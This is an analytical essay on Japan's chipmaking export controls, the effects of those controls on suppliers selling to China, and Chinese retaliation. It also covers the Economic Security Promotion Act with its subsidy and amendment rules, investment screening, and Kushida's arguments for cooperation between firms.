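A company can also lose sales because its customer can no longer buy other parts it needs. Hayakawa and Ito examine this effect in *The ripple beyond borders*, using the case of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Before Washington tightened its rules in 2020, Japanese firms supplied more of the parts in one of Huawei's leading smartphones than firms from any other country. They did not make the cutting-edge chips that Washington cut off, but Huawei has no use for their parts if it cannot get the main chip it needs to build the phone.

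Hayakawa and Ito compared 17 major Japanese suppliers and their affiliates with similar Japanese firms between 2016 and 2021. The suppliers' exports to China fell in 2020, especially to companies outside their own corporate groups. Most recovered the following year, but the firms that spent heavily on research did not, probably because they had tailored their products to Huawei and needed longer to adapt them for other customers. The suppliers also sent more to their own affiliates outside China, and their total sales held steady or grew.

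The finding about customised products comes from only seventeen firms, which made electronic parts. Toolmakers have fewer potential customers, and their machines take longer to sell. The finding still applies to them, because a specialised Japanese supplier has more to lose from one banned customer than its total sales to China would indicate.

### Materials

Japanese companies have about half of the world market for chipmaking materials. They are strongest in photoresist and in silicon wafers, where Shin-Etsu Chemical is the largest producer. The 2023 list covers neither. The closest item on it is the thin protective cover for an EUV mask, and China has no EUV machines that could use one. Japanese companies could therefore keep selling wafers and photoresist to Chinese factories after July 2023 much as before.

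Materials makers also earn money differently from toolmakers, because a factory buys a deposition tool once and runs it for years but uses up wafers and coatings every day. Every machine that Chinese factories stockpiled will need materials once it is running, so the buying spree that threatens toolmakers' later sales should help materials makers. The main risk to them is a loss like the Huawei one, in which a Chinese factory cannot get or service a vital machine and stops buying everything that goes with it.

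China depends heavily on foreign suppliers for chipmaking equipment and materials. Bernstein analysts cited by CSIS judged in 2024 that China would probably beat its 2015 targets for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. Photoresist deteriorates in storage, so a factory cannot stockpile several years' supply as it can with machines. An embargo on materials would therefore hurt Chinese chipmakers, including those making ordinary chips for cars and appliances, faster than the equipment controls have. Japanese suppliers would immediately lose all their Chinese sales of the banned products, and Beijing would have a strong reason to retaliate.

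### Retaliation and the dispute over Taiwan

China's most obvious way to retaliate is to restrict mineral exports. In August 2023, the month after Japan's rule took effect, it began restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which the semiconductor industry uses. In December it added graphite, a battery material. Given the timing, these restrictions were plausibly linked to the chip controls, though the American controls were a larger grievance and China was not responding to Japan alone.

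After Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan in November 2025, China imposed restrictions on rare earths and tourism aimed at Japan. Rare earths go into the magnets of electric motors, so a shortage threatens carmakers and machine builders well beyond the chip industry. Two months before the remarks, Kushida had predicted "far deeper pain" if Japan's next leader took a hawkish line, and the forecast was right in its broad direction.

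There is little sign of that pain in the chip industry. Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2026 were a record ¥2,443.5 billion. Its operating profit fell by 10 percent, but the decline began before Takaichi took office. In April to June 2025, profit was already down 13 percent from a year earlier as research and other overheads rose. In October 2026 the company forecast that operating profit for the current year would rise by 87 percent, to ¥1.17 trillion, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). Its finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, said he saw no sign of demand slowing.

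The AI boom could be hiding damage in China, so these results do not prove that the dispute did not hurt toolmakers. Beijing might have spared them because refusing Japanese machines would have set back China's own plans for chips. By either estimate of the Chinese toolmakers' share, foreign companies supplied at least 85 percent of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2023. Withholding rare earths or discouraging tourists, by contrast, put the immediate burden on Japan. Kushida's forecast was for Japan as a whole and did not make this distinction.

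The timing helps separate the costs of export controls from those of the dispute over Taiwan. Tokyo Electron's sales to China fell sharply in January to March 2025, ten months before Takaichi's remarks, so the dispute cannot explain that fall. TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025) attributes the company's shrinking Chinese orders to US export controls. The controls are probably one cause, along with Chinese factories' existing stockpiles of unused machines and the growth of Chinese toolmakers. The rare earth and tourism restrictions, by contrast, came more than two years after Japan's equipment controls and directly after the argument over Taiwan. They are costs of the dispute, and Japan would very likely have faced them even without METI's equipment controls.

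Public spending on domestic chipmaking is harder to attribute to the dispute, which strengthened the argument for a policy Japan had adopted and begun to fund years before. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times in December 2025, argued that the dispute had made Tokyo acutely aware of the danger of relying on Taiwan for the most advanced chips. She was making the case for Rapidus, a state-backed company that aims to produce such chips in Japan. But Nishimura had already cited ¥1.3 trillion of support for chip investment in the previous year's supplementary budget when he answered the reporter in February 2023.

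## Japan's economic security laws and Kushida's case for cooperation between firms

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the Economic Security Promotion Act, which allows subsidies for chip supplies, in May 2022. That was five months before the October 2022 US controls and fourteen months before Japan's 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment took effect. METI issues export licences under a different law, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, so it can refuse a licence to a toolmaker that receives a subsidy under the 2022 act.

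Kushida published two essays on technology cooperation with the United States in the same spring. He wanted governments to build on existing cooperation between companies. Under the new Act, officials instead decide which products matter and which investments to support.

### The four parts of the Act

The *Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security* (2022), as translated by Japanese Law Translation, sets out four systems. The first supports critical supplies. Under the second, officials vet important equipment before operators of essential services, such as power and banking, install it. The third supports research on key technologies, and the fourth keeps sensitive patent applications secret. The supply and technology parts came into force first, on 1 August 2022, according to the lawyers Sakurada, Heike and Nemoto (2022).

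The supply part matters most to chip firms because it brings them money. The cabinet can designate a product as critical if it meets four tests: people's lives or the economy depend on it, Japan relies or may come to rely too heavily on foreign sources, foreign action could interrupt the supply, and government help is necessary. The Cabinet Office's *Enhancing Supply Chain Resilience* (2025) reports 12 designated products and 125 approved company plans as of the end of April 2025. Chips accounted for 23 of the plans and $5.8 billion of the $16 billion in funds. The list had grown to 16 products by November 2026, according to Hamamoto's *What Are Specified Critical Materials?* (2026).

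In its 2023 policy for securing chip supplies, *半導体に係る安定供給確保を図るための取組方針*, METI explained why chips qualified. Japan imported about 79 percent of its chips in 2018, mainly from Taiwan, China and the United States. The ministry also worried that Japan's strong equipment and materials suppliers might follow their customers abroad, because other governments were paying chipmakers to build factories. In discussing how foreign events could interrupt supplies, METI mentioned the October 2022 US controls and the war in Ukraine, a country that supplies neon for chipmaking lasers. An ally's restrictions had thus become part of METI's case for relying less on foreign suppliers, though it did not call the United States a threat.

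### How a chip or materials project qualifies

METI's *計画申請等に関するQ＆A* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, lists four kinds of eligible project: mature chips, chipmaking equipment, chipmaking materials, and certain raw materials such as helium and neon. Advanced-chip projects, including those of Rapidus and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, are excluded because separate schemes support them.

A project normally needs at least ¥30 billion of capital investment, or ¥200 billion for power chips, which control electric current. A smaller equipment or materials project can qualify if it raises the company's production capacity in Japan by 30 percent, or replaces 30 percent of what the company buys from abroad with domestic production. Firms that make parts for equipment must also show that their parts are essential, hard to replace and at serious risk of supply disruption.

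The subsidy covers up to a third of eligible costs, which exclude land, and sometimes half for raw materials. A company with ¥45 billion in eligible costs for a photoresist plant could receive up to ¥15 billion. In return, the company must keep producing for ten years and report to METI every year. If it does not carry out the plan, METI can withdraw approval and may seek repayment.

The company must also protect its core technology by limiting which employees can see it, obtaining confidentiality pledges from them and signing secrecy agreements with business partners who hold any of it. Group companies that receive the technology have the same duties. The company must also consult METI before certain transfers to other firms or countries. METI added these conditions in March 2024.

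METI also considers whether a plan is consistent with its semiconductor discussions with the United States and other friendly countries. American views can therefore influence which Japanese factories get money as well as which machines need an export licence.

None of the tests covers whether an applicant has lost sales in China. The subsidy makes new capacity cheaper, which helps a materials maker with more orders than it can fill. It does much less for a toolmaker that METI bars from shipping to a customer.

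### Security clearances and the 2026 amendment

In May 2024 the Diet approved a system of security clearances for economic information. A 2013 secrets law had covered classified information in the civil service, and the new system extended background checks to private companies. Armstrong, Solís and Urata explain in *Economic security and new industrial policy* (2025) that the government wanted to share sensitive information about technology gaps and critical infrastructure, and hoped clearances would help Japanese companies bid for international projects. A chip firm with cleared staff could learn about a weakness in its supply chain that officials would otherwise withhold, though clearance does not entitle it to an export licence.

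The Diet amended the Economic Security Promotion Act on 10 June 2026, and the government promulgated the changes on 17 June, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について* (2026). The changes take effect in stages over eighteen months. The Cabinet Office's *経済安全保障推進法等の改正概要* (2026) says the supply provisions must start within six months, by mid-December 2026.

Those provisions require suppliers of critical products, their customers, banks and investors to try to cooperate to keep supplies stable. For example, a small company that makes an ingredient for photoresist might plan to close or sell its business. If this threatens supplies, the responsible minister can ask everyone involved for information and encourage a company to submit a supply plan. If it endangers a plan the government has already approved, the minister can also ask them to discuss keeping the business going.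 The summary mentions no power to force a sale or keep a factory open.

The government can also support important projects abroad. The state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation will provide subordinated investment, bearing losses before private investors do, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Support Economic Security Biz Projects Abroad* (2026). Jiji's example was refuelling bases, but similar investment could help fund an overseas source of chipmaking materials that private investors consider too risky.

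### Changes to the foreign trade law

Japan was tightening its foreign trade law over the same period. The reporting duty that METI had planned for sensitive technologies took effect in December 2024. Companies must report before they sign a contract for foreign investment, outsourcing or other business that would transfer such a technology. CISTEC (2025), the centre that advises companies on security-related trade, counted 15 technologies on the original list, including several used in electronic components. METI has since added others, such as battery manufacturing.

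The same law governs foreign investment in Japan. In August 2024 the government added makers of chipmaking equipment to its "core" sectors, where foreign investors must generally give notice before buying 1 percent or more of a listed company's voting rights, Fortune reported. With that change, the core sectors covered every critical product designated under the 2022 Act, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The government can therefore subsidize the maker of a designated product under the 2022 Act and also scrutinize its shareholders more closely under the foreign investment law.

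A further amendment, promulgated on 5 June 2026, creates a Japanese counterpart to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investments there. The amendment also covers indirect purchases, in which a foreign investor takes over a foreign company that owns shares in a Japanese one. According to CISTEC, most of it must take effect within a year.

### Kushida's essays of 2022

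In a March 2022 essay, Kushida starts by observing that most research, financing and exchange of technology takes place in the private sector, whatever governments pledge at summits. The essay gives the example of Komatsu, a Japanese maker of construction machinery, and Skycatch, a Californian drone-data company. Surveying a building site used to take several people about two weeks. With Skycatch's 3D maps, one person could do it in a few hours, and a later partnership with Nvidia cut the time to under half an hour. Komatsu gained a service it could not have built alone, and Skycatch gained a global partner.

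Kushida concludes that officials should first find out where companies create value and then remove the obstacles to it. In his June essay, he also warns that government agencies on both sides can undermine the wider cooperation by pursuing their own narrow aims. The essay misdates President Biden and Prime Minister Kishida's May 2022 Tokyo summit to May 2021.

Both essays predate the October 2022 controls. Kushida was describing obstacles such as slow approvals and poorly designed rules, before either government imposed broad restrictions on chipmaking sales to China.

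### Domestic cloud providers

The June essay discusses an LDP proposal that domestic cloud companies should handle sensitive government information. Kushida tests the idea by dividing digital infrastructure into three layers. The bottom layer consists of data centres, cables and wireless networks. Platforms, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, run on top of these and provide computing resources. Applications, the software that people and businesses use, run on the platforms.

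Security at one layer does not guarantee security at another. A country can buy all its network equipment from trusted domestic firms and still lose data through a foreign platform or a smartphone app. Kushida also doubted that Japanese providers, which mainly offered local infrastructure and customised applications, could protect data better than global companies that spend billions on their platforms.

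His three layers are a good answer to the assumption that domestic equipment is automatically safe. They are less useful for the party's other worry, that a US law, the CLOUD Act, might let American authorities demand data that an American company stores in Japan. Kushida answers that a Japanese legal expert rejected this reading of the law and that assurances from Washington would help. But a government that fears depending on a foreign power may not be satisfied with that power's assurances, even if the platform is technically secure.

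The government went on to support domestic capacity by designating cloud programs as a critical supply. It had approved 11 plans by April 2025, with a fund of about $1 billion. Measures for cloud and data-centre operators were still under study in 2026. Kushida's emphasis also changed slightly. In 2022 he described American platforms mainly as a base on which Japanese startups could grow cheaply. By August 2025 he was also pointing to the large digital services deficits that Japan and South Korea ran because they depended on American technology companies.

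### American investment screening

Kushida's second example concerns Japanese companies and venture capital funds that wanted to invest in American startups. After Congress expanded CFIUS's powers in 2018, reviews could take so long that investors lost the deal. The United States exempted certain investors from Australia, Canada and Britain in 2020 and added New Zealand in 2022, but not Japan. Kushida urged Washington to add Japan quickly.

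In Kushida's clearest example of one agency undermining another's work, American leaders were promising closer technology ties with Japan while a committee led by the US Treasury held up the investments that would create them.

Japan had tightened its own screening in 2020, partly to match its allies. It lowered the threshold for advance notice in sensitive sectors from 10 percent of a company's shares to 1 percent. Armstrong and colleagues note that this had not earned Japan an exemption by January 2025, when they finished their paper. They also doubt that Japanese ministries have enough skilled staff to assess the extra cases, since 56 percent of listed companies operate in the designated sectors. If the new Japanese committee is slow, American investors in Japanese startups could soon make the same complaint Kushida made on behalf of the Japanese.

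### The proposal for Japan and South Korea

In August 2025, Kushida also applied his approach to Japan's partnership with South Korea. Four days earlier, Prime Minister Ishiba and President Lee Jae Myung had met in Tokyo and discussed cooperation on AI and hydrogen. In *How Technology Cooperation Can Help Japan and South Korea Seize the Moment*, Kushida (2025) wanted the leaders to start from problems that both countries share, above all ageing populations and too few workers.

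He proposed bringing officials, large companies and startups together to use AI and robots in farming, construction, transport and services. He also suggested joint meetings on "age-tech" (technology for older people's care, health and mobility) and closer links between Japanese and South Korean startups and investors. The United States could help through Silicon Valley, but the plan did not depend on American help. The Korea Economic Institute's *The Trump Effect on South Korea-Japan Relations* likewise describes the two countries drawing closer without active American involvement at the highest level.

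The proposal is practical, and a trade dispute could not easily block most of it. But it leaves out the chip supply chain, where Korean factories and Japanese suppliers already depend on each other. Kushida mentions semiconductors only as an industry that American tariffs had hurt. He also warns that relations tend to suffer when a left-leaning Korean president faces a right-leaning Japanese leader. Takaichi's rise produced that combination two months later.

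### Cooperation and strategic indispensability

Japanese policy starts from two aims set out in a 2020 Liberal Democratic Party paper, strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability. Strategic autonomy means reducing dependence on foreign countries enough for society to keep functioning under pressure. Strategic indispensability means making products that other countries cannot easily do without, which gives Japan influence over them and makes them less likely to cut Japan off.

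Kushida measures a technology by the value companies create with it. In his June essay, he argues that platforms and applications capture far more value than network equipment, and compares the stock market values of Amazon and Google with those of Nokia and Ericsson. Indispensability depends instead on how hard a product is to replace. A photoresist supplier may earn far less than Google, but a chip factory cannot run without photoresist. A policy based only on where companies make the most money would miss much of Japan's strength in semiconductors.

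Komatsu and Skycatch succeeded by combining what each knew, whereas a company that takes METI's money must protect its core technology and consult the ministry before certain transfers. These conditions do not necessarily prevent a partnership with an American firm, but they add a government check to the kind of exchange Kushida wants to make easier.

Still, METI's account of the industry gives Kushida some support. In its 2023 policy, the ministry makes the same complaint about in-house development as Nishimura and adds that Japan failed to build international partnerships. It also explains that toolmakers adjust their machines to each customer's chips, so a factory cannot easily switch suppliers. Japanese equipment is therefore hard to replace partly because its makers have worked so closely with foreign customers. If Japan guards its technology so tightly that this work suffers, it could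 weaken the position it is trying to protect.

### Dependence on China

Armstrong and colleagues find that Japan has made little progress in reducing its dependence on China. Japan bought at least half of its imports from China in 1,406 of 4,344 product categories, compared with 567 for the United States and 221 for Germany. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports rose from 50 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2022.

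The rare earth figures show that Japan's dependence grew in years when it already knew the danger, since China had informally cut off rare earths in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing captain's arrest. The figures end in the year the 2022 Act passed, so they cannot show that it failed. The authors say it is too early to judge the strategy overall.

The evidence on companies is a problem for Kushida's approach. In a 2023 survey by Japan's chamber of commerce, 56.5 percent of small and medium-sized firms had taken no measures against economic security risks, compared with 9.3 percent of large ones. Many firms wanted information and money from the government. A company that buys cheaper Chinese minerals keeps the savings, while much of the harm from a cutoff falls on its customers and the wider economy, so a company left to judge value for itself will usually spend too little on a second supplier.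 Partnerships can help it find one, but someone still has to pay the price difference, which is the best argument for the subsidies.

### What firms can do when governments restrict sales

Japan's 2019 dispute with South Korea shows that companies can sometimes blunt export restrictions. During a row over compensation for wartime forced labour, Tokyo withdrew fast-track export approval for three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study by Makioka and Zhang, which found that Japanese and Korean companies both invested more in Korea, while some trade went through the United States or Europe. These adjustments weakened the restriction's effect, but they also moved some activity out of Japan. By using its indispensability as a weapon, Japan gave customers a reason to rely less on its exports.

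Companies have much less room to work around the 2023 equipment controls than they had under Tokyo's earlier controls on sales to Korea, which slowed sales without banning them. METI can refuse a licence to export a listed machine to China. Building the machine in China would require permission to transfer the technology, and the United States and the Netherlands restrict similar equipment. Cooperation can help a toolmaker develop products for customers elsewhere, but the toolmaker would still need a licence to export listed machines to China.

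Closer ties with American firms can add to the restrictions. In December 2020 the US government put the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its trade blacklist. Armstrong and colleagues found that Dutch exports of chipmaking equipment to China then fell significantly, while Japanese exports showed no clear effect, probably because Dutch machines contained more American technology, which brought them under US law. A Japanese toolmaker that follows Kushida's advice and develops its next machine with a Silicon Valley partner may get a better product, but it may also need the US government's permission to sell it.
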